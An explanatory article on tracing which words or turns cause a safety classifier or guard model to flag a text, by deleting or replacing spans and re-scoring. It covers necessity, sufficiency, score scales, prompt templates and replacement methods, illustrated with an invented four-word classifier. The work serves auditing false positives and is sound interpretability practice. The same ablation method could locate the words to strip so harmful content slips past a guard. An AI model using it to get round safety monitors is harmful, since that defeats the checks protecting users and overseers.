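# Locating the text that triggers a safety classifier by editing the input and re-running it

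## What a flag is and what it means to locate its cause

A safety classifier, or guard model, reads a text and scores how likely it is to be harmful or to break a policy. Whoever runs the classifier sets a threshold, and the classifier flags a text as unsafe when its score reaches that threshold. Companies use these classifiers to check what people type into a chatbot, what the chatbot writes back, or both. Most classifiers return only a score or a label, so finding out which words caused a flag requires changing part of the text, running the classifier again and comparing the two results.

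Prompt Guard is Meta's classifier for text that tries to make a language model ignore its instructions. On its page at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, a user named GoominDev noted in a post titled *How to detect words?* that the model displays a score when the input contains profanity or an injected instruction, and asked how to find which words had produced it. Meta replied that Prompt Guard could not yet classify individual tokens (the words or parts of words that a model reads). As a workaround, it suggested splitting the input in half and scanning each half, recursively, to find a section that might be triggering the model. This is easy to do, but the question of which words caused the score has at least two meanings, and scanning halves answers only one of them.

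### From text to score to flag

Three kinds of safety classifier are in common use, and they arrive at a score differently.

Prompt Guard is a small encoder, which Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M* lists as a DeBERTa-v2 text-classification model, a relative of the BERT networks of the late 2010s. Such a network turns each token into a vector that depends on the surrounding tokens, and its last layer turns those vectors into one probability per class. Its successor, Prompt Guard 2, has two classes, benign and malicious. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Prompt Guard 2*, the score is the probability of "malicious" and the verdict is the more probable class, which is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* gives a score of 0.001 for "Hello, world!" and 1.000 for a blunt demand to disregard earlier instructions. The model reads at most 512 tokens at a time, and Meta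 recommends splitting longer prompts into segments and scanning each one, so a flag on a long prompt already shows which segment triggered it.

Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard are language models used as safety classifiers. The guard receives the conversation and a description of what counts as unsafe, then writes a verdict, typically "safe" or "unsafe". To get a score instead of a yes or no, one uses the probability that the model assigns to the word "unsafe" at the start of the verdict. Some guards have more labels. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one that uses "controversial" as well as "unsafe", so the operator also has to decide which labels count as a flag.

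A probe is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum, whose input is a large language model's activations, the numbers inside that model while it processes the text. Since the large model is running anyway, the probe adds very little computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports probes that perform about as well as classifiers built from Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro with a fraction of the computation, and Google DeepMind has deployed probes informed by that work to guard against misuse for cyber attacks. A probe can produce a value at every token, and these values must then be combined into one score. Averaging them means that a short passage in a long text hardly changes the score, while taking the maximum allows a single token to determine it. The paper's own design, MultiMax, was more accurate on long prompts than probes that average.

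A probe's per-token values may not locate the trigger, because the activations at each token carry information from earlier tokens, and the peak can come well after the words that produced it. The token-level variant of Qwen3Guard, the only guard here built to mark a position, has a similar limitation. Its developers made the training labels by looking for the first token at which a response turns unsafe. They had one model continue the response from successive points to see whether unsafe text followed, and a second model judge the text up to each point on its own. Where both checks indicated unsafe text, they labeled that token and all later ones unsafe. A classifier trained this way marks the point at which a response has become unsafe, which is useful for cutting off a response while the chatbot is still writing it. But the labels treat all earlier words as safe, even if those words contributed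 most to making the response unsafe.

A flag depends on the threshold as much as on the score. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), on classifiers for Anthropic's Claude models, sets the threshold so that each system refuses 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. A threshold chosen this way depends on how many refusals the operator will tolerate, and it can be far from 0.5. The same score may therefore produce a flag in one deployment but not in another. The paper also combines probes with separate classifiers in two stages, so anyone tracing a flag has to find out which stage raised it, because re-running the other stage would explain a different decision.

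### Who needs the responsible words

A service that handles a million exchanges a day and refuses 0.1% of them will refuse about a thousand a day, many of them presumably harmless. Someone has to review the complaints. The reviewer of a false positive wants to know what in the text triggered the classifier, which could be a single word, a combination of words or something else, such as formatting.

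A moderator, by contrast, owes a reason to a user who objects to a decision already made. Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, count understanding and appealing a system's decisions among the main purposes of explanation. A wrong reason does harm even when the decision was right, because the user will act on it.

An auditor may face a flag on a forty-turn conversation in which no single message looks alarming. Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026) point out in *Beyond Unsafe Detection* that a verdict on the whole conversation doesn't show which turns contributed. They trained a model to rank the user's words as evidence. When they deleted the top-ranked words, up to 15% of what the user had written, 50.6% of Llama Guard's verdicts on one test collection changed from unsafe to safe, compared with 17.7% when they deleted words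 at random. So in current guard models too, some verdicts depend on particular words that can be located. But about half of Llama Guard's verdicts didn't change, and for ShieldGemma only 28.7% changed, compared with 15.2% at random.

### The counterfactual question

To say that a span of text (a run of neighbouring tokens, from one word to a whole turn) caused a flag is to compare the text's score with the score it would have received if that span had been removed or changed. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) point out in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that people often present importance scores without mentioning any alternative input, even though a word is "important" to a prediction only by comparison with an input in which something uninformative replaces it. Their formulas therefore include an explicit Replace function,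 which specifies what goes in the gap. The replacement can be nothing, a mask token, a neutral word, or a word that a language model proposes. A claim such as "The word *kill* raised the score by 0.3" is therefore incomplete unless it also states what replaced *kill*.

Ablation means removing or neutralising part of the input and running the classifier again. It requires no access to the model's internals, which is why *Interpretation Meets Safety* (2025), a survey of interpretation methods for language-model safety, calls this family of methods model-agnostic. Ablation can be used on an encoder, a language-model guard or a probe, as long as one can submit a text and see the output.

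Explaining a model's prediction by editing its input is an older idea than safety classifiers. Robnik-Sikonja and Kononenko (2008), in *Explaining Classifications For Individual Instances*, explained single predictions by comparing a model's output with and without the value of one attribute. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across an image and recorded how the probability of the correct class changed with its position, to learn whether the network was recognising the object or its surroundings. When the square covered a dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply and the network's top prediction became "tennis ball", which was also in the picture. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, erased one word at a time from film reviews and measured the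 change in the log-likelihood of the correct sentiment. They also trained a system to find the fewest words whose removal changes the decision. Covert (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, grouped 26 existing methods into one family. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which behaviour of the model they explain and how they summarise each feature's influence.

### A classifier small enough to check by hand

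With a real classifier nobody knows the right answer in advance, which makes it hard to see when a method goes wrong. An invented classifier helps. Take this text of twelve words, an everyday question from someone at a computer:

*How do I kill a Python process that ignores the terminate signal*

The invented classifier looks for four words only. Let k, t, g and p be 1 if "kill", "terminate", "ignores" and "Python" are present, and 0 if they are absent. It computes

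z = −2 + 5(k + t − kt) + g − 2p

and turns z into a probability, the score, by the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The quantity z is the log-odds or logit, the logarithm of the probability of "unsafe" divided by the probability of "safe". The classifier flags a text when the score reaches 0.5, which is the same as z reaching 0.

The expression k + t − kt equals 1 when the text contains "kill", "terminate" or both, so these words add 5 points in total whether one or both appear. "Ignores" adds 1 point, and "Python" subtracts 2 because it suggests that the text is about programming. For the full text, z = −2 + 5 + 1 − 2 = 2, which gives a score of 0.881. The classifier therefore flags the text, which is plainly a mistake.

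### Would the flag vanish, or would the span do it alone?

Suppose the reviewer suspects that "kill" triggers the flag. One test is to delete the word and see whether the flag goes away. In the invented classifier it stays, because "terminate" is still there, z is still 2, and the score doesn't change. Another test is to delete everything except "kill". Then z = −2 + 5 = 3, the score rises to 0.953, and the text is still flagged. So "kill" is enough to cause the flag but isn't necessary for it, and a reviewer who ran only the first test would have wrongly ruled the word out.

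The deletion test checks whether a span is necessary for the flag, while keeping the span and deleting everything else checks whether it is sufficient. In *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021) call these two notions the building blocks of all successful explanations and criticize research on explaining models for applying them inconsistently. A set of units whose removal turns the flag off is a flip set. In the example, "kill" and "terminate" together form one, since removing both lowers z to −3 and the score to 0.047. A set that still produces the flag when everything else is removed is a sufficient set, and here each of the two words is one by itself. The units in a set need not be contiguous. "Kill" and "terminate" are seven places apart, so the shortest span containing both is eight words long.

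A word can also be necessary without being sufficient. Balkır and colleagues give the example "I hate women". In a hate speech classifier that works properly, "women" should be close to necessary, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech, but far from sufficient, because merely mentioning women is harmless. They define both properties as frequencies rather than by the result of a single edit. A word's necessity is how often replacing it changes the label, measured on texts that resemble the original, contain the word and receive the same label. Its sufficiency is how often inserting it restores the original label, measured on similar texts that lack the word and receive the other label. These two numbers are more informative about a faulty classifier than a single importance score. If an identity word is sufficient, we should expect false positives on sentences like "I live with two women".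 If it is not necessary, the classifier may be ignoring who or what is under attack, and we should expect it to flag sentences like "I hate oranges".

Scanning each half of the text separately, as Meta advises, tests for sufficiency, because each half is scanned with everything else deleted. If one half is flagged, it contains enough to cause a flag. That doesn't show whether the original flag would have disappeared without that half, which may well be what the user who asked "which words caused the score" meant.

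Whether to test for necessity or sufficiency depends on who is asking. A user appealing a flag mostly wants to know what would have had to be different to avoid it, which is a question of necessity. A developer who suspects that the classifier overreacts to certain words wants to know whether those words are enough to trigger it, which is a question of sufficiency. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) finds that each kind of explanation is often incomplete and that the two complement each other, so it seems best to run both tests when resources allow.

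### The same two questions as numbers

A yes or no throws away information, because a span can move the score a long way without carrying it across the threshold. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that give reasons for their outputs, turned both questions into differences between scores. Write f(x) for the score of the text x, and r for the span or set of words under suspicion. Then

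comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

Comprehensiveness is the drop in score when r goes. A high value suggests that r mattered to the prediction, a low one that it did not. A negative value means that the model became more confident without r, which in the example is what happens if one deletes "Python". Sufficiency is the drop when only r stays, so here a low value is the good one: near zero, r alone carries the score. The name invites mistakes, since in Balkır and colleagues' usage a higher sufficiency means a more sufficient word. For the invented classifier the values are these, with differences taken before rounding:

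| r | Score without r | Comprehensiveness | Score of r alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "kill" | 0.881 | 0.000 | 0.953 | −0.072 |
| "kill" and "terminate" | 0.047 | 0.833 | 0.953 | −0.072 |
| "ignores" | 0.731 | 0.150 | 0.269 | 0.612 |

"Ignores" fails both yes-or-no tests because the text is still flagged without it and the word alone is not flagged. It still contributes to the score, but this can be seen only in the score differences.

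Neither number means much without the size of r. If r contains all twelve words, deleting it lowers the score to 0.119, a comprehensiveness of 0.762, and keeping it gives a sufficiency of exactly zero. That comprehensiveness is almost as good as for the right answer, but selecting every word does not narrow down the cause. DeYoung and colleagues therefore compute the metrics at fixed sizes, from the top 1% of tokens to the top 50%, and average over them. Hase and colleagues do much the same with shares of 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. For a single flag, the equivalent is to report the number of words in the suspected set alongside its two scores.

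### A convincing answer and a true one

A colleague who saw the twelve-word question and knew that a safety classifier had flagged it would probably point at "kill". That explanation is plausible. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use plausibility for how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness for how accurately it reflects what the model did. Here the plausible explanation is about half right. A user who accepted it and asked the same harmless question without "kill" would get the same score of 0.881, and would have good reason to distrust the next explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who relies on a model's prediction of reoffending and on the reasons displayed with it. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because nothing about it prompts the judge to doubt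 it.

The distinction matters in practice because plausibility is much easier to measure. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for safety evaluation, scores the evidence that guard models cite by its token overlap with annotated evidence. This is a fair test of whether a guard cites the right passages, but it cannot show that those passages produced the verdict. DeYoung and colleagues make the same reservation about comparing a model's reasons with human ones. In their experiments on film reviews, they ranked words by attention weights (the weights with which a network combines its tokens) and by LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on many altered copies of the text. The attention ranking agreed better with human annotators (0.417 against 0.280 on their measure of agreement), but LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129). These were BERT-era models,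 and the figures would differ today, but there is no obvious reason why the two properties would now coincide. Subramanian and colleagues also tried a baseline that selects words by how risky they look on the surface. Deleting those words changed 7.2% of Llama Guard's verdicts, fewer than deleting words at random.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness must not rely on human judgement or human-made labels. If people could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning, they would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn when to trust the model, even though the highlights would not reflect its reasoning. Ablation meets their requirement because it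 relies on the classifier's own scores. This does not make its answers perfectly faithful, and Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method's are. They prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is for a particular model and set of inputs.

Because of the rule against human labels, the tests above address only what caused a flag, not whether it was correct. They work the same way on a text that deserved its flag. Whether a flag was correct can still affect the sign of a word's importance score. Li and colleagues measured how erasing a word changes the likelihood of the *correct* label. To diagnose errors, they looked for words with negative importance, whose removal improves the prediction, such as "bonehead" in a review that praised "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". For a false positive, the correct label is "safe", so the words that caused the flag have negative importance by this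 measure. DeYoung and colleagues and Hase and colleagues instead use the label the model predicted, which makes the importance of the same words positive. Their convention is more convenient for tracing a flag, because one can follow the "unsafe" score throughout without first settling whether the classifier was right.

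## Choosing the score, the units and the text that may be edited

Before the first edit, the investigator has to decide which score to record, how much text to remove at a time and which parts of the input to leave unchanged. Different choices can lead to different answers for the same classifier and text.

### The flag, the probability and the log-odds

As the word "ignores" showed, an edit can change the score without changing the flag, so recording only the flag is not enough. The probability reflects such edits, but near 0 and 1 it barely moves even when the log-odds change substantially. If removing a sentence lowers the log-odds from 6 to 4, the probability falls only from 0.998 to 0.982. The same 2-point drop from 1 to −1 would lower the probability from 0.731 to 0.269 and clear the flag at a threshold of 0.5.

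The flattening can also rank words in the wrong order. In the invented classifier, "Python" subtracts 2 points from the log-odds and "ignores" adds 1, so "Python" has twice the effect on the log-odds. But deleting "Python" changes the probability by only 0.101 (from 0.881 to 0.982), while deleting "ignores" changes it by 0.150 (from 0.881 to 0.731).

Current guards often produce scores in the flat region. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) revealed prompts to guard models a tenth at a time and recomputed the probability of "unsafe" after each step. For WildGuard, Qwen3Guard and other guards that write a verdict, the probability often jumped from low to nearly certain when one suspicious phrase appeared. After such a jump, further evidence can barely raise the probability.

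Ranking edits by the change in log-odds is therefore better, with the log-odds calculated from the unrounded probability, because a score printed as 1.000 could stand for log-odds of 8 or 15. Log-odds can also mislead, since a fall from 12 to 9 is large but does not change the classifier's decision if the threshold is at 0. So it helps to convert the threshold to log-odds too (a probability of 0.9 becomes 2.2) and note each copy's distance from it.

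Neither scale gives the probability that a text is actually harmful. Across seven test collections, Lek and colleagues found an average gap of about 14 percentage points between the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard's confidence and its accuracy. The gap matters little when comparing edited copies under one guard, but it makes the scores of two guards hard to compare.

### Guards that write a verdict

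Llama Guard 4 returns text and no number: its verdict and, after an "unsafe", the violated categories, according to its model card, Meta's *Llama-Guard-4-12B*. Ready-made software may not help: Mozilla.ai's library for running guard models leaves the score empty for this family, according to its page *Llama Guard*. One has to read the score from the model itself. To do so, submit the complete prompt, stop before the guard writes anything, and look up the probabilities of "unsafe" and "safe" as the next token. The score is

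ℓ = log P("unsafe") − log P("safe")

The guard computes each token's probability by exponentiating its raw output and dividing by the sum of the exponentials over the whole vocabulary. That sum is the same for both words and cancels, so ℓ is the difference between their raw outputs. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)) converts ℓ into the probability of "unsafe" when only these two answers are considered. If the two words together have little probability, most of it is on other tokens, perhaps a line break or a field name, and ℓ means little. In that case one appends the fixed opening to the prompt and measures ℓ at the token that follows.

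It is easy to use the wrong probability as the score. In *How to get the probability score from Llama-Guard*, ctdfuji asked on Hugging Face for code to do this, and other users replied with several versions. One prints the probability of whichever token the guard chose, which is 0.9747 for "unsafe" on a reply that tells someone who feels low to get drunk, and 0.9998 for "safe" on an explanation of how to kill a process in Linux. A script that stored only the numbers would rank the harmless reply as the more dangerous one. Another version looks up "unsafe" under token number 39527, although the earlier output shows 39257. It would run without an error and return the probability of an unrelated token. Converting the token numbers back into words before the first run catches this mistake.

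The generative version of Qwen3Guard writes its label in a structured reply, and *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety evaluation of Arabic language models, extracts the label by pattern matching. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* defines a strict mode, which counts "controversial" as unsafe, and a loose mode, which counts it as safe. If the guard gives "safe" a probability of 0.30, "controversial" 0.45 and "unsafe" 0.25, the log-odds of an unsafe verdict are log(0.70/0.30) = 0.85 in strict mode and log(0.25/0.75) = −1.10 in loose mode. An edit that only shifts probability from "unsafe" to "controversial" lowers the loose score but does not change the strict score.

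The streaming version of Qwen3Guard outputs a probability for each risk level, at the last token of a user's message and at every token of a response. In their tests, its developers flagged a response only when two neighbouring tokens were both classified as unsafe or controversial. To match that rule, the score for a whole response should be calculated by taking the lower value in each pair of neighbouring tokens, then the highest of those lower values. If four tokens score 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7, the number to record is 0.6. The 0.9 would not have caused a flag because the token next to it scored only 0.2.

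### Guards that reason before answering

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) presents two open-weight models that label content under a policy the operator supplies. The models generate reasoning before the verdict. This reasoning usually determines the verdict, so the probability of the verdict token is close to 0 or 1. Another run on the same text may produce different reasoning and the opposite verdict.

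The score should be the probability of a violation averaged over all the reasoning that the model might produce. The share p of runs that end in a violation, out of n randomly sampled runs on the same text, estimates this probability with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). If the model flags the original in 16 of 20 runs and a copy without one sentence in 10 of 20, the drop is 0.30 with a standard error of 0.14, which is suggestive but could be chance. With the same shares in 100 runs each, the standard error of the drop falls to 0.06.

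If the software provides the probability of the verdict token, averaging that probability over the runs gives a somewhat steadier estimate than counting verdicts. Averaging probabilities is safer than averaging log-odds, because one extreme run can dominate a mean of log-odds. When all runs agree, the log-odds of the share of runs flagged are infinite. A common fix is to add half a run to both the flagged and unflagged counts, so that 20 flags out of 20 become log(20.5/0.5) = 3.7. That is the highest possible score with 20 runs, so scores still flatten near certainty.

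With sampling switched off, the model produces only one line of reasoning per text. This looks more repeatable, but an edit can then change the reasoning for incidental reasons, which can't be detected from a single run.

The settings must match those of the deployment that raised the flag. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* describes three levels of reasoning effort and several output formats, from a single 0 or 1 to a structured record with a rationale. According to OpenAI, the model reasons more carefully when it has to give a rationale, so switching to the single digit because it is easier to score may change the classifier's behavior. Intermediate software can also change it. Mozilla.ai's library, for example, adds an instruction so that the reply ends in VIOLATION or SAFE, according to its page *gpt-oss-safeguard*. The structured record can also include a "confidence" entry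 such as "high", but the model generates this entry as text, and it is not a measured probability.

### Tokens, words, sentences or turns

Smaller units give a more precise location and cost more runs. For a conversation of 10 turns, 60 sentences, 900 words and 1,200 tokens, the number of edited copies is:

| Unit | Removing each one | Removing every pair |
|---|---|---|
| Turn | 10 | 45 |
| Sentence | 60 | 1,770 |
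| Word | 900 | 404,550 |
| Token | 1,200 | 719,400 |

With a reasoning guard and 20 runs per copy, removing each word once takes 18,000 runs. Trying every combination of words is infeasible even for short texts. In *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability*, Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020) used passages averaging 137.7 words in 5.1 sentences. A passage of that length has about 34 combinations of sentences and 2.8 × 10^41 combinations of words.

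They also measured how this affects accuracy. Their classifiers judged whether a passage answered a question, so the correct explanation was the sentence containing the answer. With one of the classifiers, their method scored 88.6 out of 100 for picking out that sentence when it removed sentences and used 10 edited copies. LIME, which removes words, scored 37.7 with 10 copies and 58.0 with 100. The test favours sentences because the correct explanation was always a sentence, and the classifiers were from the BERT era. The result is still a good reason to use large units when only a few runs are possible. Removing sentences also leaves more natural text than removing scattered words. Rychener and colleagues suggest that words may be the better unit for tweets and other short texts, and paragraphs for long texts with closely connected sentences.

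Single tokens are rarely a good unit to edit. If a tokenizer splits "skill" into "s" and "kill", deleting the first token adds a trigger word to the text. Deleting part of a word can also cause the tokenizer to split the rest differently on the next run. It is safer to remove whole words from the text and tokenize the result again. Single tokens are also hard for people to judge. Qwen3Guard's developers asked annotators to mark the earliest unsafe sentence in a response, because annotators agreed too little about tokens.

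The usual compromise is to remove one turn at a time, then one sentence at a time within the turn that mattered, then one word at a time within the sentence that mattered. In the example, this takes about 31 runs instead of 900: 10 for the turns, about 6 for the sentences and about 15 for the words. It saves runs by discarding most of the text early, but the discarded text may include the trigger. If "kill" and "terminate" were in different turns of a conversation scored by the invented classifier, removing either turn alone would leave the score unchanged, and both would look irrelevant.

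### The text that stays fixed

A guard's input contains more than the text under suspicion. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives the full prompt for Llama Guard 4: a task description, the list of unsafe categories, the conversation with each message labelled "User" or "Agent", and an instruction to assess only the last message from one of the two. The markers around these parts are ordinary text, so a script that deletes words from the whole prompt can delete the markers as well. It can also delete parts of the policy, whose longer version includes words such as "murder" and "hacking". The score could then change because the policy was different, which would not measure the effect of the user's words.

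Speaker labels need the same protection. If the guard is classifying the last "Agent" message and an edit removes both the message and its label, the guard will classify the previous "Agent" message instead. Keeping the label and replacing only the words avoids this. Meta also specifies that the input must leave out the agent's reply when the guard classifies a user's message, and must include both the message and the reply when it classifies the reply.

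The trigger can still lie outside the message being classified. Lek and colleagues took 250 safe responses, paired each one with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one, and had guard models classify the response. With the unsafe prompt, the share flagged rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard and 13 for Llama Guard 4. It did not rise for ShieldGemma, which uses a separate template for responses. So when Qwen3Guard flags a response, the user's prompt is worth editing too, in separate runs to keep the two effects apart. Editing the prompt this way leaves the later replies unchanged, whereas replaying the whole conversation could change them.

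### Does the same text get the same score twice?

Even without sampling, a guard may give the same text slightly different scores on different runs. Computers round after each arithmetic step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. The order can depend on how many texts the hardware processes together. Meta's sample code for Llama Guard 4 uses bfloat16, a 16-bit format with two or three significant digits. Between 16 and 32, it can represent only multiples of 0.125. If the raw outputs for "safe" and "unsafe" lie in that range and the software keeps them in bfloat16, the log-odds change in steps of 0.125, so smaller effects disappear or look larger than they are.

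Software pads the shorter texts in a batch, which are usually the edited copies. If the padding goes at the end, code that reads the last position gets the output for padding instead of the verdict.

A simple check is to score the unedited text ten times alone and ten times in batches with edited copies. The range of those scores is the noise level, and a single edit that changes the score by less than that has no demonstrable effect. With a hosted service, one should also rescore the original from time to time, since the provider may update the model during the experiment. Some guards are random by design. LLaDA-Guard, from Lek and colleagues, hides random parts of the text, compares how well each label helps to reconstruct them, and averages over three samples by default. It therefore needs repeated runs, as a reasoning guard does.

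### Length limits and windows

Suppose a classifier takes at most 512 tokens, as Prompt Guard 2 does, and the software cuts off the end of a 600-token text. Deleting 40 tokens near the beginning adds 40 tokens to the input that were previously cut off. If these contain another trigger, the score may stay the same or rise even though the deleted words caused the original flag.

Splitting a long text into windows and taking the highest score causes a similar problem. A deletion shifts all later text forward, so a phrase that was split between two windows may end up whole in one, or a whole phrase may be split. The remedy is to find the window that triggered the flag, save its text separately, confirm that it gets the same score alone, and make all edits inside it. If windows overlap, two of them may contain the same trigger, and each needs its own test.

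Larger guards accept much longer inputs, but the limit depends on the deployment. The hosting company DeepInfra lists a limit of 163,840, presumably in tokens, on its *Llama-Guard-4-12B* product page, while Meta's model card gives no figure. Software that shortens a prompt from the front may cut off the policy. Reasoning guards also have an output limit. OpenAI advises against capping the output, because the model needs room to reason. If a run stops before the verdict, its result is missing, but a script that looks for the word "unsafe" would count it as safe.

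### Checklist before the first edit

- Reproduce the original flag with the same model version, policy, template, output format and threshold.
- Save unrounded log-odds and the flag for every run; for a reasoning guard, save all the verdicts, their mean and their spread.
- Decode the token numbers for "safe" and "unsafe", and check that the code reads the position where the verdict appears.
- Mark which text may change, and lock the policy, section markers and speaker labels.
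- Begin with the largest sensible unit and never cut inside a word.
- Measure the noise level on the unedited text, alone and in batches.
- Count the tokens, and if the text exceeds one window, work inside the window that raised the flag.

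## Deleting or replacing one piece at a time

The simplest experiment is to remove one unit, run the classifier, put the unit back and move on to the next. The importance of unit i is the drop in score that its removal causes:

a_i = f(x) − f(x₋ᵢ)

Here x₋ᵢ is the text without unit i, so a_i is the comprehensiveness of a single unit. A negative value again means that the unit lowered the score. This method, called leave-one-out, takes n + 1 runs for a text of n units, one for the original and one for each deletion.

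### Twelve words, thirteen runs

For the twelve-word question about the Python process, the invented classifier gives these results:

| Word removed | z | Score | Importance (probability) | Importance (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 0.881 | | |
| "kill" | 2 | 0.881 | 0.000 | 0 |
| "terminate" | 2 | 0.881 | 0.000 | 0 |
| "ignores" | 1 | 0.731 | 0.150 | 1 |
| "Python" | 4 | 0.982 | −0.101 | −2 |
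| any other word | 2 | 0.881 | 0.000 | 0 |

This ranking wrongly puts "ignores" first. "Kill" and "terminate" get the same importance as "how" and "the", because when only one of them is deleted, the other still triggers the classifier. A developer who believed this ranking might retrain the classifier until it no longer reacted to "ignores". The classifier would then score the question 0.731 and still flag it.

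More runs would not help, and neither would a different scale, since "ignores" also leads in log-odds. Replacing the word instead of deleting it would not help either, because the classifier responds to only four words and treats any other word like a gap. So a zero from leave-one-out does not rule a word out as a trigger. A large drop is more informative because it shows that the score falls when that one unit is removed, although the removal method may account for part of the fall.

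### Six ways to fill the gap

If one shortens the question to *How do I kill a Python process*, only one trigger remains. The invented classifier gives it a z of 1 and a score of 0.731. Without "kill", z is −4 and the score is 0.018. An investigator can take "kill" out in at least six ways, and each corresponds to a different question:

| Replacement operator | What the classifier receives | Question | Access needed |
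|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "How do I a Python process" | What if the user had left the word out? | Any guard |
| Mask or unknown-word token | The same text with a special token in the gap | What if there were a word here that the model could not read? | A tokenizer with such a token |
| Zero embedding | Six words, and a vector of zeros in place of "kill" | What if this position had no content? | Model internals |
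| Attention masking | All seven words, but the other six cannot draw on "kill" | How much do the other positions depend on this one? | Model internals |
| Neutral synonym | "How do I stop a Python process" | Is it the word or its meaning? | Any guard |
| Sampled words | Several texts, with "run", "debug", "kill" and so on in the gap | How much does it matter which word is here, given the rest? | Any guard, plus a language model |

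**Deletion** is the easiest method, but *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021) points out that the remaining text may no longer make sense to the model. In *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, Harbecke and Alt (2020) imagine a film-review classifier that treats ungrammatical text as negative. Deleting almost any word from a review it correctly rates as positive, such as "It's a masterpiece", breaks the grammar and lowers the score, so every word looks important. Deleting words from a negative review changes nothing, so no word looks important. Similarly, if a safety classifier treated ungrammatical text as a sign of unsafe content, each deletion would raise the "unsafe" score a little and hide part of the trigger's effect.

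**A mask token** stands for a hidden word that BERT-like encoders learn to guess during pre-training. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) left it out of its comparison because a classifier never encounters this token in its own training, but did test the unknown-word token, which stands for anything missing from the vocabulary. Guards built on recent language models usually have neither token, since their tokenizers can assemble any string from smaller pieces. Typing the word "mask" in brackets doesn't solve this, because the guard processes it as ordinary text, perhaps as a sign that someone has redacted something sensitive.

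**A zero embedding** replaces the word's vector with zeros, a vector that matches no word. Published results under this name need care, because Kim and colleagues instead inserted BERT's padding token, whose number in the vocabulary is zero. Their classifier rated the review "It's also, clearly, great fun" positive with a probability of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with padding lowered the probability to 0.890, so the comma appeared to contribute 0.089. Replacing it with the word "a" gave 0.977, which suggests that most of the drop came from the padding rather than the loss of the comma.

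**Attention masking** leaves the word in the text but prevents the other tokens from using it. If the mask covers every layer, the effect on the other tokens is the same as deleting the word, except that their position numbers keep a gap. If it covers only some layers, information about the word can still get through the unmasked ones. *DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a method for training reasoning models to refuse fewer harmless requests, masks the markers of the chat template. The aim is for the model to make the same decision whether or not those markers are masked.

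**A neutral synonym** keeps the sentence grammatical and its meaning roughly the same. If "stop" lowers the score as much as deleting "kill" does, the classifier was reacting to the word. If the score stays high, it may be reacting to the meaning, but a single synonym can't establish that. With "terminate" in place of "kill", the invented classifier still gives 0.731. An investigator might conclude that it responds to the idea of ending a process, when it just has both words on its list. Trying several synonyms makes this mistake less likely. The choice of synonyms is a matter of judgement, so the write-up should list the ones used.

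### Averaging over the words that could have been there

Sampling from a language model has the best theoretical justification of the six. The score "without word i" is not well defined, because a classifier can only score a complete text. One can instead treat the word as unknown and average over the words that might have stood there:

f(x₋ᵢ) ≈ Σ_w p(w | rest of the text) · f(x with w in position i)

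This is the ordinary rule for averaging over an unknown quantity, which statisticians call marginalising. Each term has two factors. The first is the candidate word's probability from a language model such as BERT, which sees the text with the original word hidden and gives a probability for every word in its vocabulary. The second is the safety classifier's score for the text with the candidate word in place. Kim and colleagues named the method input marginalisation. They subtract the log-odds of the average from the log-odds of the original score. Harbecke and Alt, who published the same idea a few months earlier, subtract probabilities.

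The full sum takes 30,522 runs per position, one for each entry in BERT's vocabulary. Kim and colleagues skipped candidates with a probability below 0.00001 and divided the sum by the total probability of the rest. That left 791 candidates per position on average, and the resulting importance scores had a correlation of 0.9999 with those from the full sum. A cut-off of 0.001 left only 33 candidates, and the correlation was still 0.9928. Even with 791 runs per word, the 900-word conversation in the earlier example would need 711,900 runs, compared with 901 for deletion. If two words are removed, BERT fills the gaps one after the other, so that its second prediction takes the first replacement into account.

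Averaging over sampled replacements can uncover effects that deletion misses. Harbecke and Alt looked at the review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", which a RoBERTa classifier correctly rated as negative. Of the methods they compared, only the two that sampled replacement words gave "forced" a high importance. This was because replacing it with "warm", "beautiful" or "wonderful" changed the rating to positive, although "cold" and "old" left it negative.

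That example also shows a weakness of sampling replacements. "Wonderful" is praise, so the classifier's verdict changed as much because "wonderful" was added as because "forced" was removed. Similarly, a sampled "prevent" or "report" could make a text look harmless to a safety classifier, and the change would be attributed entirely to removing the original word.

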